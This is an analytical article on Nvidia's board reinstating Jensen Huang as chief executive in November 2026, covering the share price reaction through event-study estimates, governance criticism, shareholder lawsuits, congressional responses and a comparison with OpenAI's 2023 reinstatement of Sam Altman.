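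The board seat matters because the directors can dismiss Huang as chief executive but normally cannot remove him from the board. He had given up the seat when he resigned on 11 November, but the directors gave it back to him twelve days later, before they knew what Kim would find.

The board could also have barred Huang from decisions about Megaspeed, Southeast Asian customers and the people he had reportedly been involved with until the investigation ended. Kress and the sales and legal chiefs could have handled those matters with little disruption to Nvidia. Alternatively, the board could have given him a temporary technical post under Kress. This would have kept his knowledge of future chips inside the company, which Trump said he was afraid of losing. But a founder with his standing might well have refused the post, and even if he had accepted, his colleagues would have gone on treating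 him as the boss.

The strongest argument against attaching conditions to Huang's reinstatement is that they would have drawn attention to doubts about him. Customers and officials might have hesitated to deal with a chief executive on probation, and investors wanted the uncertainty to end. But the doubts already existed, and the board had confirmed as much by continuing the investigation.

### The terms

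The board reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and director, the three positions he had given up, effective immediately. Delaware law normally lets the remaining directors fill an empty seat, so he did not need a shareholder vote to rejoin the board. Shareholders will vote on directors at the next annual meeting, when the current one-year terms end.

Jones stayed on as board chair, the one clear difference from Huang's position before the scandal, when Nvidia had no chair. Kress gave up the interim post and continued as chief financial officer. She again reported to Huang, a week after telling investors that Nvidia was reviewing the kind of customer financing he had built up.

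The announcement includes no trial period, no limit on Huang's authority to make decisions and no change to his pay. It mentions the new national security committee and the search for a compliance chief, but neither is a condition of his employment. Nolan listed what controls Nvidia would place on Huang as one of the questions left open by his return.

Nvidia also reported the reinstatement in an SEC filing the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive* (2026). The SEC's rules on disclosing a new chief executive's pay don't cover private promises about his behavior, so the directors could have extracted such promises from Huang without disclosing them. If they did, keeping quiet was a mistake, because the promises would have answered much of the criticism.

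### What Huang told employees

Huang spoke to employees in the lobby of Nvidia's headquarters on the day of the announcement. According to *Woman hugs Jensen Huang in emotional return to Nvidia* (Stevenson, 2026), he said he was "terribly sorry" for putting them "through all of this" and promised to be "a better CEO the second time around". People cheered, and one employee crossed the room to hug him.

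Huang was more specific at the company meeting the next day, in remarks that Kabas (2026) published in *TRANSCRIPT*. He told staff that he had submitted his resignation because he had violated the code of conduct, and added, "I would have asked that of you." This explanation was much clearer than the one Nvidia had given investors. It also differed from that of President Trump, who had told CNBC the day before that the board forced Huang out, though he also said that he knew perhaps one of its members.

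Huang then asked why, in that case, he was back. He said that breaking the code is never acceptable, but that the company always considers every employee's facts and circumstances, and that the directors had "deeply contemplated" his.

This fairly describes how companies apply such codes, but it does not explain the timing. The circumstances of his relationships did not change between 11 November, when the board accepted his resignation, and 22 November. The directors may have learned something in between that made his conduct look better, though neither he nor Nvidia has described any such information. Otherwise, the circumstances that changed were the share price and the president's opinion, which would help few other Nvidia employees who broke the code.

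## How Nvidia's share price responded to each decision

Nvidia's shares fell 28 percent from 11 to 20 November 2026, following Jensen Huang's resignation, then rose 31.5 percent on 23 November, the day the company announced his reinstatement. That rise added nearly $1 trillion, the largest one-day gain in market value on record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Many people took the gain as a measure of Huang's value to the company, as in the headline of Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026). The share prices imply a smaller figure, because much of the market value regained that day had been lost for reasons other than his resignation.

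### Prices around each date

The market values below assume 24 billion shares. The row for 19 November covers four sessions, including the day of the quarterly results and the board's refusal to take Huang back.

| Date | News | Closing price | Change since the row above | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record close | $239.24 | | $5.7 trillion |
| 30 October | Day after the first press report | $204.63 | −14.5% | $4.9 trillion |
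| 6 November | Last session before the board's first statement | $186.64 | −8.8% | $4.5 trillion |
| 9 November | First session after the board announces its investigation | about $178.60 | −4.3% | $4.3 trillion |
| 11 November | Last session before the resignation is public | $173.73 | −2.7% | $4.2 trillion |
| 12 November | Resignation announced | $166.19 | −4.3% | $4.0 trillion |
| 13 November | Last session before the week of the results | $162.85 | −2.0% | $3.9 trillion |
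| 19 November | Two days after the results and the refusal | $145.98 | −10.4% | $3.5 trillion |
| 20 November | Reports that the SEC is examining Nvidia's accounting | $125.53 | −14.0% | $3.0 trillion |
| 23 November | Reinstatement announced | $165.05 | +31.5% | $4.0 trillion |

The sources agree on the important closes. *Jensen Huang is Back. Nvidia Gained $1 Trillion* (Singh, 2026) and *Jensen Huang Is Back and Nvidia Just Soared 31%* (Phillips, 2026) both give figures that put the 20 November close at $125.53. Phillips's figures also put the 23 November close at $165.05, which matches the 31.48 percent gain reported by Xinhua. *NVIDIA Surges 31%* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives $164.50, probably an after-hours quote. The 30 October price is calculated from the monthly loss in *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (Dow Jones, 2026), and the 9 November price from a rounded percentage.

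Some widely repeated figures were correct only briefly. During trading on 12 November, AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the week's loss at about $800 billion. The shares recovered most of that day's fall, and by the close the loss since 6 November was about $490 billion. The Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg put the scandal's cost to Nvidia at more than $700 billion by 18 November, and two days later the loss since 6 November had doubled to nearly $1.5 trillion. Nolan reported that the shares were up roughly 34 percent at midday on 23 November, but they then slipped back a little.

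Investors hardly reacted in the days after the first report about Alice Huang, and the shares were still at about $200 on 4 November. They fell 9.2 percent the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026), but shares in many other companies involved in building AI data centers also fell, according to Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Nvidia's shares first clearly diverged from the market on 9 November, after the board announced its investigation and Huang admitted to an affair. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, rose 2.4 percent that day while Nvidia fell 4.3 percent, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Stock Sinks*.

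### How an event study works

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a price move came from a particular piece of news. They first work out what the share would probably have done that day without the news, based on the wider market. The difference between that expected return and the actual one is the abnormal return:

**Expected return = α + β × market return**

**Abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

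Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 2 typically rises 2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from several months of trading before the event. Alpha is tiny for a single day, so the example below sets it to zero.

Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent on 23 November, from $125.53 to $165.05, while the S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent. With a beta of 1, the expected return is 4.7 percent and the abnormal return is 26.8 percent, or about $800 billion based on Friday's market value of $3.0 trillion. With a beta of 2, the expected return is 9.5 percent and the abnormal return is 22 percent, or about $660 billion. A beta of 2 is probably more accurate, since Nvidia's shares tend to swing more than the market.

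The same calculation for the other main dates gives this:

| Date | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return if β = 1 | Abnormal return if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | −4.3% | +2.4% | −6.7% | −9.1% |
| 12 November | −4.3% | −0.4% | −4.0% | −3.6% |
| 20 November | −14.0% | −3.7% | −10.3% | −6.6% |
| 23 November | +31.5% | +4.7% | +26.8% | +22.0% |

Huang's resignation produced the smallest abnormal return of the four. An event study measures only the response to unexpected news, and by 12 November traders had been wondering for days whether he would go. If they already thought his departure 70 percent likely, the announcement would have added only the remaining 30 percent of the loss. His return surprised people far more, because Harvey Jones, the board's chair, had ruled it out six days earlier.

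A longer window avoids some of this problem. Nvidia's close on 23 November, with Huang back, was 0.7 percent below its close on 12 November, the day the company announced he had gone. The S&P 500 fell 4.7 percent over the same period, so Nvidia beat the market by about 4 points assuming a beta of 1, or about 9 points assuming a beta of 2. That is a relative gain of roughly $160 billion to $350 billion, far less than $1 trillion. It probably understates the effect of his return, because the SEC news also came out during this period and pushed the price down.

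### Why the method works badly here

An event study assumes that the market would have moved the same way without the news. This is nearly always true for a small company, but only two companies had more influence on the S&P 500 than Nvidia going into 23 November, according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, gained more than $2 trillion that day, and Nvidia accounted for close to half of that gain.

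Because the S&P 500 includes Nvidia, comparing the two understates how unusual Nvidia's move was. If Nvidia made up about 5 percent of the index on Friday, which is a rough estimate, it contributed about 1.6 percentage points of the index's 4.7 percent rise. The other companies would then have risen about 3.3 percent on average. Measured against them, with a beta of 1, Nvidia's abnormal return would be about 28 percent instead of 26.8 percent.

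Correcting for the effect of Huang's return on other companies is much harder. On 23 November, CoreWeave rose 22.3 percent and Dell, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, rose more than 20 percent. An index of chip companies gained 14 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Measured against that index, Nvidia's abnormal return falls to 17.5 percent, or about $530 billion. But Huang's return caused some of that 14 percent gain, so this comparison subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure. Using the S&P 500 instead leaves much of the chip sector's general recovery in the result.

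On 12 November AMD rose 5.9 percent and Broadcom 5.5 percent as investors looked for companies that might gain from Nvidia's trouble, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Comparing Nvidia with a chip index that includes these rivals would therefore exaggerate its abnormal loss that day.

The timing also makes the effect of the news hard to isolate. Nvidia published it at 8:55 a.m. on 23 November, according to 24/7 Wall St., but Betz (2026), in *Stock futures rebound as battered AI, chip stocks rally after sell-off*, reported that shares in Nvidia and other chip companies were already rebounding by then. A study using minute-by-minute prices could exclude that earlier rise. However, President Donald Trump had posted on Sunday that he hoped the board would rehire Huang, so some early buyers may have been betting that it would.

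### What else moved the price

Nvidia's share price was already falling before the scandal. By 30 October it was 14.5 percent below its record, and the first day's news about Alice Huang could explain at most a little of that decline. Investors worried that AI companies were spending too much, often with borrowed money, and that the profits might never justify it. Rising interest rates made the borrowing more expensive. Candidates who wanted to slow data center construction then won in the midterm elections, which worsened fears of a bubble (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*).

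These fears peaked on 20 November. AMD, Micron and Broadcom all fell more than 10 percent that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), although none of them had lost a chief executive. Japan's and South Korea's main stock indexes had each fallen more than 5 percent overnight. Nvidia fell 14 percent, more than its competitors, but most of that drop looks like part of the same sell-off.

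The reported SEC inquiry into Nvidia's accounting is the most likely reason for the rest of the fall in the share price on 20 November. That part of the fall may say little about Huang's value as chief executive, because a company can have an accounting problem under anyone. The inquiry also covers a period when Huang was in charge, so investors who sold that day may have been worried about what Nvidia did under him.

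The record results on 17 November, by contrast, raised the share price, but only briefly. Nvidia rose more than 4 percent in after-hours trading and was still up early the next day, according to Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE USA/Uneinheitlich* (2026). By the close on 19 November, it was 10 percent below its level before the results week. Good profits evidently did little to calm people who doubted they would last. It is impossible to say how much of the decline came from Jones's refusal to bring Huang back, because he announced it within an hour of the results.

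Relief explains part of the rebound. Glen Smith of GDS Wealth Management told Xinhua that the reinstatement removed "a key level of uncertainty" from AI shares, and a measure of expected market swings fell by nearly 26 percent. The shares might well have risen too if the board had named a respected outsider on 23 November, since that would also have ended uncertainty. The size of that rise would have been the best available measure of how much of the $1 trillion was due to Huang himself.

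Huang also returned with the president's support. On 23 November a CNBC panel debated whether Trump had given AI stocks a "presidential put", according to 24/7 Wall St. A put is a contract that protects its owner against falling prices, and the panel was debating whether investors now expected the White House to step in whenever AI shares fell too far. Some buyers may have bought because they expected that protection, or gentler treatment from regulators, rather than because of Huang's skill.

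### How analysts read it

Thomas Martin of the investment firm Globalt thought the rally supported the idea that Huang is "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade". Dan Ives, who had seen no chance of a comeback, told Nolan that the board "had no choice". Singh was more cautious, noting that technology shares were recovering before the announcement. He gave more weight to the brokerage Oppenheimer, which downgraded Nvidia after Huang resigned, while still calling the business strong, and upgraded it again when he returned. Unlike most traders, Oppenheimer's analysts had explained their decisions, and both times their reason was who ran the company.

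Oppenheimer's reversal is good evidence that some professionals valued Huang highly, but it is little help in judging whether they were right. They had only eleven days to observe Nvidia without him, and its sales forecast rose during that time.

Others thought demand for AI chips mattered most. On 12 November Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management told Xinhua that the AI revolution was "way bigger" than Nvidia, and that customers would switch if AMD's or Google's chips became better. His argument is reassuring about AI but gives investors a fairly weak reason to hold Nvidia shares. Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management was more hopeful about Nvidia. He expected volatility but thought the fall could become a buying opportunity, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Slip as Wall Street Weighs Nvidia's CEO Crisis*.

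After the rebound, traders on another CNBC program doubted that one appointment could fix the slowing growth in spending by Nvidia's largest customers or the industry's circular financing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Best Day Since 2003* (2026) reported that the chart analyst Katie Stockton expected the shares to reach about $208 at most, well below October's record.

Phillips found six earlier cases since 2007 in which a US company worth at least $500 billion gained 20 percent or more in a day. Five of the six were lower a week later, which gave the doubters some support, but five were higher after a year. The exception, Oracle, lost more than half its value. Six cases are too few to base a forecast on, and none of them involved a returning chief executive.

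Nvidia's shares fell again on 24 November as the rally in AI stocks faded (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*). In early December they dropped 7.8 percent after the company delayed its quarterly report, Inquisitr reported. Huang was in charge when the shares fell on this bad news about the company's controls.

### What a price can tell a board

The directors owe a duty to shareholders, so they could not ignore a fall of more than $1 trillion in Nvidia's market value. They could see from it that investors had little confidence in the plan for replacing Huang. A long slump could also have made the company's engineers easier to hire away.

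But the directors could not tell from the falling share price which remedy to choose. On 20 November they could have named a successor, published more about the accounting questions or promised to decide on Huang by a fixed date. Any of these might have helped, but the directors tried none of them before adopting the remedy that the president and many investors were demanding.

Delaware law does not require directors to do whatever raises the share price fastest. In 1989, Time's directors turned down Paramount's bid of $200 a share so they could combine with Warner, and the state's courts let them. Nvidia's board could have waited for the findings of Joon H. Kim, its outside investigator, even if the shares had kept falling, as long as it had honestly concluded that waiting was better for the company.

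The board also knew more than traders, who had only public statements, because it had questioned Huang and could ask Kim what he had found so far. The jump on 23 November therefore does not prove that the decision was right. Investors bought partly because the board had told them that Huang was candid and posed no security risk, so if either claim was false, the rise was based partly on an error.

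A share price also leaves out most of the harm to people other than shareholders. If Nvidia's secrets or chips reached the Chinese military, much of the harm would fall on the United States, and shareholders might suffer little. The share price therefore could not measure the value of national security, which Nvidia's directors had called "paramount" on 8 November.

The directors also had a personal stake in the share price. If Jones still owned the roughly seven million shares he held in June, he lost about $430 million on paper between 6 and 20 November and regained about $275 million on 23 November. Shareholders generally like directors to own stock because it gives them a reason to care about the company's value, but it also made it harder for Jones to tolerate another week like the one that had just ended.

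## How experts, investors and lawmakers judged the board

Most of the governance experts who commented publicly condemned Nvidia's board for reinstating Jensen Huang on 23 November 2026, and members of both parties in Congress demanded explanations. Many investors welcomed his return, but some sued. The directors would probably survive a lawsuit over the decision itself, because Delaware courts consider how a board reached its decision and whether it acted honestly, but seldom whether the decision was right.

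### What the law asks of directors

Kahl (2026) opens *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* by quoting Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, which puts a company's "business and affairs" under the direction of its board. Nvidia's directors could listen to President Donald Trump, the petition's signers or a large investor, but they had to choose the chief executive themselves.

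A shareholder who challenges such a choice has to overcome the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that the directors decided properly. The shareholder can rebut this presumption by showing that the directors had a personal interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in gathering information.

Directors occasionally lose in court. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, who had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the merger agreement. The sale price was more than 40 percent above the market price, but the court held that this did not excuse the directors' carelessness. By the same reasoning, the jump in Nvidia's share price on 23 November would not protect its directors if they had decided carelessly.

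Delaware has since let companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. Shareholders seeking damages from directors therefore usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

The Blue Bell ice cream case concerned the duty of oversight, which directors breach if they have no way of hearing about major risks or if they knowingly ignore serious warnings. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a lawsuit in which shareholders accused Boeing's directors of treating the first 737 MAX crash as a public relations problem instead of asking whether the plane was safe. The case settled for $237.5 million.

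### The three decisions

Accepting Huang's resignation is the easiest decision to defend. He had admitted to falling short of the company's standards, and a board cannot force a chief executive to stay. The directors, none of whom stood to gain personally, acted fast, but their alternative was a fight with a founder.

The refusal to take Huang back was also an ordinary business judgment, but it carries a different legal risk because Harvey Jones, the board's chair, announced it to investors. Someone who sold at the close on 20 November, believing Huang was gone for good, missed a gain of $39.52 a share on the next trading day. Some directors reportedly wanted Huang back even then, and a lawyer for that investor would want to know how many. If most directors agreed with Jones, his statement was true when he made it.

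The reversal is the hardest of the three decisions to defend. The directors had talked to Huang at length and heard from the government, which is much more than Trans Union's board did. But they had hired a lawyer, Joon H. Kim, to find out what happened, and they voted before he had finished. A court might find the vote unwise but not grossly negligent. Bad faith would be even harder to prove, because a director who feared a longer slump or a fight with the government was worrying about Nvidia's interests.

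The oversight duty matters less for the vote than for the directors' conduct before and after it. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and a shareholder could try to show that the directors knew of the suspicions earlier and did nothing. The directors have certainly known since November, so if Nvidia breaks export rules under Huang from now on, they will find it much harder to argue that nobody warned them.

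### Changing course in six days

Umesh Ramakrishnan, a cofounder of the executive search firm Kingsley Gate, thought the board had advertised "its incompetence" by reversing its most important decision within six days (Kahn, 2026, *Incompetent or pragmatic?*). Charles Elson, the governance expert who had argued that nobody is above company policy, saw "a total lack of backbone" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*). CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* quoted a prominent expert who called the reversal a "lack of courage".

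Speed alone is a weak reason to criticize the board, because a board that learns something important on a Saturday should not wait a month just to look consistent. Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, made a more useful point when she told Kahn that boards can change their minds, but shareholders will want to understand what changed. Nvidia's announcement gave them little explanation, and many will have concluded that the falling share price was the real reason. They may also be less likely to believe Jones the next time he tells them what the board intends.

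Ford also blamed the lack of a succession plan, and said the episode showed how hard it is for a board to hold its position when a company is built around one person. Kahl similarly asked why Nvidia's directors seemed unable to offer investors a credible alternative to Huang. This criticism is hard to answer because it does not depend on secret intelligence or on who phoned whom that weekend. But Kahl's title goes too far, because the board could still have waited or brought Huang back on conditions.

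The startup investor Paul Graham had criticized the directors from the opposite position. According to Nolan's report, he wrote on 20 November that everyone in tech thought they had made a huge mistake, "Except the board. But they are not in tech." The claim that they are not in tech is unfair to Jones and Brooke Seawell, both formerly of Synopsys, and to the venture capitalists on the board. But Graham's criticism shows that the board would also have faced harsh criticism for standing firm.

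### Rules that bend for a founder

Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, told Bomey, "Just because Jensen Huang is indispensable doesn't mean he should be unaccountable." He worried that Nvidia's rules now depended on outside pressure and the share price. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a leadership expert at Yale, thought the decision would make it easier for other executives to ignore the relationship policy. He also thought the whole board should resign.

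Jeff Christian, who runs the search firm Christian & Timbers, defended the board, telling Kahn that Huang's "continued absence was a greater detriment to the company than his reinstatement."

Christian and Jaworski could both be right. Huang may be so valuable that Nvidia is better off with him, and he may still have deserved a penalty. The directors could have taken him back and also cancelled his bonus or published a reprimand. Neither penalty would have hurt him much financially, but either would have shown 42,000 employees that the code applies to the chief executive. Nvidia announced no penalty beyond the twelve days he had spent out of office.

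Elson also objected that Huang had hidden the affair from the board, which made it hard to rely on anything he told the directors later. McDonald's had already run into this problem. In November 2019, after a short investigation, its board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee and let him keep a payoff worth about $40 million. A tip the next year led the company to evidence of three more relationships with employees, which he had concealed. McDonald's sued him and recovered more than $105 million. There is no public evidence that Huang concealed anything comparable after he returned, but the McDonald's case is a good reason for a board to finish its investigation before saying it is satisfied with an executive's candor.

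The reinstatement also affected Colette Kress, who had just run the company. Elson said Kress had reportedly clashed with Huang over some of his most aggressive financing plans, and added, "I'd leave if I were her." Bomey also cited a Bloomberg report that the board had not consulted Nvidia's senior leaders, who learned of the decision only at the last minute. Consulting them would have been awkward, since they were about to work for Huang again. But they knew better than the directors how he treated people, and some might have spoken frankly to Jones in private.

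### A president's influence on the choice

Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, told Huamani and Chan that the idea of an independent board "sort of goes out the window" if a president tells it what to do. He called this "crony capitalism". Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, saw it as part of the Trump administration's habit of interfering in management decisions. The Business Times reported that Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia University calls this habit "Presidentialism", and found it most evident when a powerful chief executive's closeness to Trump insulates him from his own board.

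The board was right to ask the government about security, but letting the same officials recommend the interim leader is harder to defend, because the directors could not easily accept their assurance about security and then decline their recommendation.

The longer-term problem is whether the board can discipline Huang. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, thought Huang had learned that he could get away with anything. That may be too strong, because Trump said his assurance covered only what officials knew, and he could drop Huang if something worse came out. But the next time Nvidia's directors consider overruling their chief executive on a matter the White House cares about, they will have to think about how the president might react, which most boards never have to do.

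Critics also blamed the directors' long service. Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve eight years at most. Her limit would remove five of Nvidia's ten independent directors: Jones, Seawell, Tench Coxe, Mark Stevens and Dawn Hudson. The guideline is sensible, but long service does not explain the reversal, because the five newer directors, including Suzanne Nora Johnson, who had joined in July, also voted for Huang.

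### What shareholders wanted

Jesse Fried, who teaches corporate governance at Harvard Law School, thought the directors had met their fiduciary duty. He told Kahn that a board's job is to "generate long-term value for shareholders", and that the market's reaction that morning suggested Nvidia's board had served them well. He was speaking "at a high level", and one morning's reaction is weak evidence about the long term. But directors work for the shareholders, and he was right that most of them seemed to want this outcome.

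Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar also expected many investors to welcome Huang back because of his record, but added that his return did not settle who was best placed to oversee the company's main risks. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University's business school, drew the opposite conclusion from the same duty to shareholders, telling Huamani and Chan that shareholders "should demand a new board".

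Some investors had raised the issue of the board's oversight before the reinstatement. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, wrote to the directors about it on 20 November. It had also campaigned over board accountability at McDonald's. Such groups own little stock themselves, so their influence depends on persuading larger shareholders.

Nvidia's largest shareholders include index fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which cannot simply sell their shares in a company they dislike. They usually talk to boards in private and then vote. Proxy advisers, which recommend how institutions should vote, normally publish their advice shortly before the annual meeting. If Nvidia keeps to its usual calendar, both groups will give their clearest judgment of the directors around June 2027.

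Huang could have put pressure on the board as a shareholder. While he was out of office, he could have nominated two directors, according to Hindustan Times' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang can nominate two directors to company board* (2026), though they would have had to qualify as independent. Two seats would not have given him control, but with his support among shareholders his candidates might well have won, and every director who opposed his return would have risked losing a seat. There is no evidence that he threatened to nominate anyone, but the directors would have known that he could.

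### The lawsuits

Shareholders have brought class actions and derivative suits. In a class action, investors claim that false statements cost them money, and the company pays them if they win. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors or executives on the company's behalf, and the company receives any money recovered.

The class actions came first. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy* describes one filed before the resignation, most likely on 9 November, that accused Nvidia and Huang of misleading investors about national security concerns and risks to the company's reputation. By early December at least four investor suits were pending in federal court in San Francisco, according to *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times.

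The title comes from Frank Bottini, a lawyer who was watching Huang testify on 3 December. A transcript released the next day shows that Huang had also told House members under oath that by early 2026 he personally knew of evidence of chip diversion. That helps the plaintiffs if Nvidia was telling investors something different at the time. Lipton expects the most important complaint to come after a judge picks a lead plaintiff, probably a large institution that can afford a more detailed case.

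Reed Kathrein predicted "potentially one of the largest settlements in securities-fraud history". His firm has not yet sued but is looking for clients, so he has an obvious interest in saying so. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Huang knew of espionage or illegal diversion and that his concealed affairs mattered to investors. Michael Klausner, who studies securities litigation at Stanford, warned that the fall in the shares after Huang resigned could also be a serious problem for them. Nvidia could argue that investors sold because they had lost Huang, not because they had learned the truth about Megaspeed. The jump in the shares when he returned would support that argument.

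Steve Schnipper filed a derivative suit in California on 18 November against Huang, Kress and current and former directors. He alleges that Nvidia's filings and proxy statements were misleading about Megaspeed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). Another California suit accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. The sum alone is weak evidence, because Nvidia's insiders hold so much stock that they could have sold that much without knowing anything about Alice Huang.

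Only Rob Jennis's suit directly attacks the reinstatement. He filed it on 4 December in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company law. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026), he argues that the directors knew Trump's endorsement was "no substitute for their own investigation". He also alleges that the board had found that Huang "lied to it for a year". If evidence supports that, it will be very hard to explain why the board was satisfied with his candor. Jennis accuses Huang himself of breaching his duties by concealing the relationship, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*.

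Before a court hears any of this, Jennis has to show why he should be allowed to sue on Nvidia's behalf, since that decision normally belongs to the board. He claims that at least half of the eleven directors, meaning six, cannot act independently of Huang. Huang is one, and the five with the most obvious ties to him are Coxe, Jones, Stevens, Seawell and Neal, whose former law firm has long worked for Nvidia. Jennis would probably need all six, because the other five directors have weaker links.

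Delaware judges do not usually treat long service or friendship as enough to show that a director lacks independence, and a 2025 change in the law made it harder to challenge directors whom a listed company has classed as independent. Jennis could instead argue that the directors face a real risk of personal liability, but he would again have to prove bad faith. Kathrein thinks the derivative cases are particularly strong. Their story is more persuasive, but many such suits fail at this first hurdle.

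### Congress

Some Republicans had wanted Huang out before he resigned. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said on 10 November that the potential for extortion was so great that "he's got to go" (Gil, 2026, *Republicans Threaten to Subpoena Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). Cramer thought the chance that someone could blackmail Huang was reason enough for him to leave, and did not claim that Huang had leaked anything. That standard is closer to the one for security clearances than to the one in Nvidia's code of conduct.

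After the reinstatement, Republicans criticized the board and their own president together, which they had rarely done. Senator John Cornyn of Texas responded to Nvidia's assurance by asking, "No national security risk? Based on what?" Senator John Curtis of Utah asked which officials had advised the board and what they had told it. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wrote that Huang's "behavior does not support reinstatement", according to *Sen. John Curtis demands answers on government’s role in Nvidia CEO reinstatement* (2026), a New York Times article in The Salt Lake Tribune.

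Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska made the harshest criticism, writing that a Chinese spy had "compromised and exploited" Huang and that Nvidia should have moved on without him. Mollman pointed out in *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return* that no public evidence has established the spy claim. Cornyn and Curtis took a more defensible position because they asked questions that Nvidia could answer.

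Democrats directed more of their anger at Trump. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Representative Robert Garcia of California objected to a president influencing the board of a company he had invested in, and that other leading Democrats promised investigations once they take control of Congress in January. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that senior Democrats on two committees had already opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia after the resignation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who called the reinstatement "reckless", is due to lead the Banking Committee.

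By early December, Congress had scheduled hearings only for Huang. He gave House investigators a recorded interview on 1 December, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later, and was due at a classified session of the House Intelligence Committee on 10 December. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wanted the directors to testify in public too. Their testimony could be more useful than more testimony from Huang, because only they know what they asked him and what the officials told them.

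Congress cannot undo the appointment, but it can restrict Nvidia's exports. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas used the reinstatement to promote his Chip Security Act, which aims to make exported AI chips easier to track, and Cramer called for "the strictest export controls possible". If Huang's return helps such bills pass, Nvidia could lose sales that it might have kept under someone else, a risk that defenders of the decision seldom considered. However, some of these lawmakers wanted tighter controls long before November.

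### The comparison with OpenAI

Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI in November 2023 is the obvious precedent, since he too was back within two weeks.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | The board dismissed Altman | Huang resigned, probably to avoid dismissal |
| Who could replace the directors | Only the directors themselves | Shareholders, at the annual meeting |
| Main pressure on the board | Nearly all the staff, Microsoft and other investors | Trump, the share price and major customers |
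| Time until return | Five days | Eleven days between announcements |
| Directors afterwards | Three of the four who dismissed him left | All ten stayed |
| Board seat | Returned after about four months | Returned at once |
| Outside review | Finished before he got his seat back | Unfinished when he got his seat back |

On paper, OpenAI's directors were nearly immune to outside pressure, because they controlled a nonprofit with no shareholders and their duty was to its mission, not to investors' profits. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, which made the employees' threat to leave credible. Nvidia's directors gave way to people who could hurt the company without leaving it, or who could sell its shares in seconds. On the day the resignation was announced, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* that Huang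 lacked the votes to choose the board by himself, but Huang turned out not to need them.

OpenAI changed more afterwards. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board, and the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, which found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI also added three directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Altman ended up more secure than before, so the changes were hardly a victory for the old board. But most of the people who judged the review had not taken part in dismissing him.

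Nvidia had not replaced any director by early December. According to Now Finance's Hong Kong report *輝達丨據報考慮全面改組董事會* (2026), Semafor reported that the company was considering replacing some directors and enlarging the board, while a person familiar with the directors' thinking told CNBC that they planned no sweeping overhaul for now. Both could be true if the board adds a few people and keeps the rest. Even two or three new directors would help if they joined before Kim reports, since they would not have to defend a vote they cast on 22 November.
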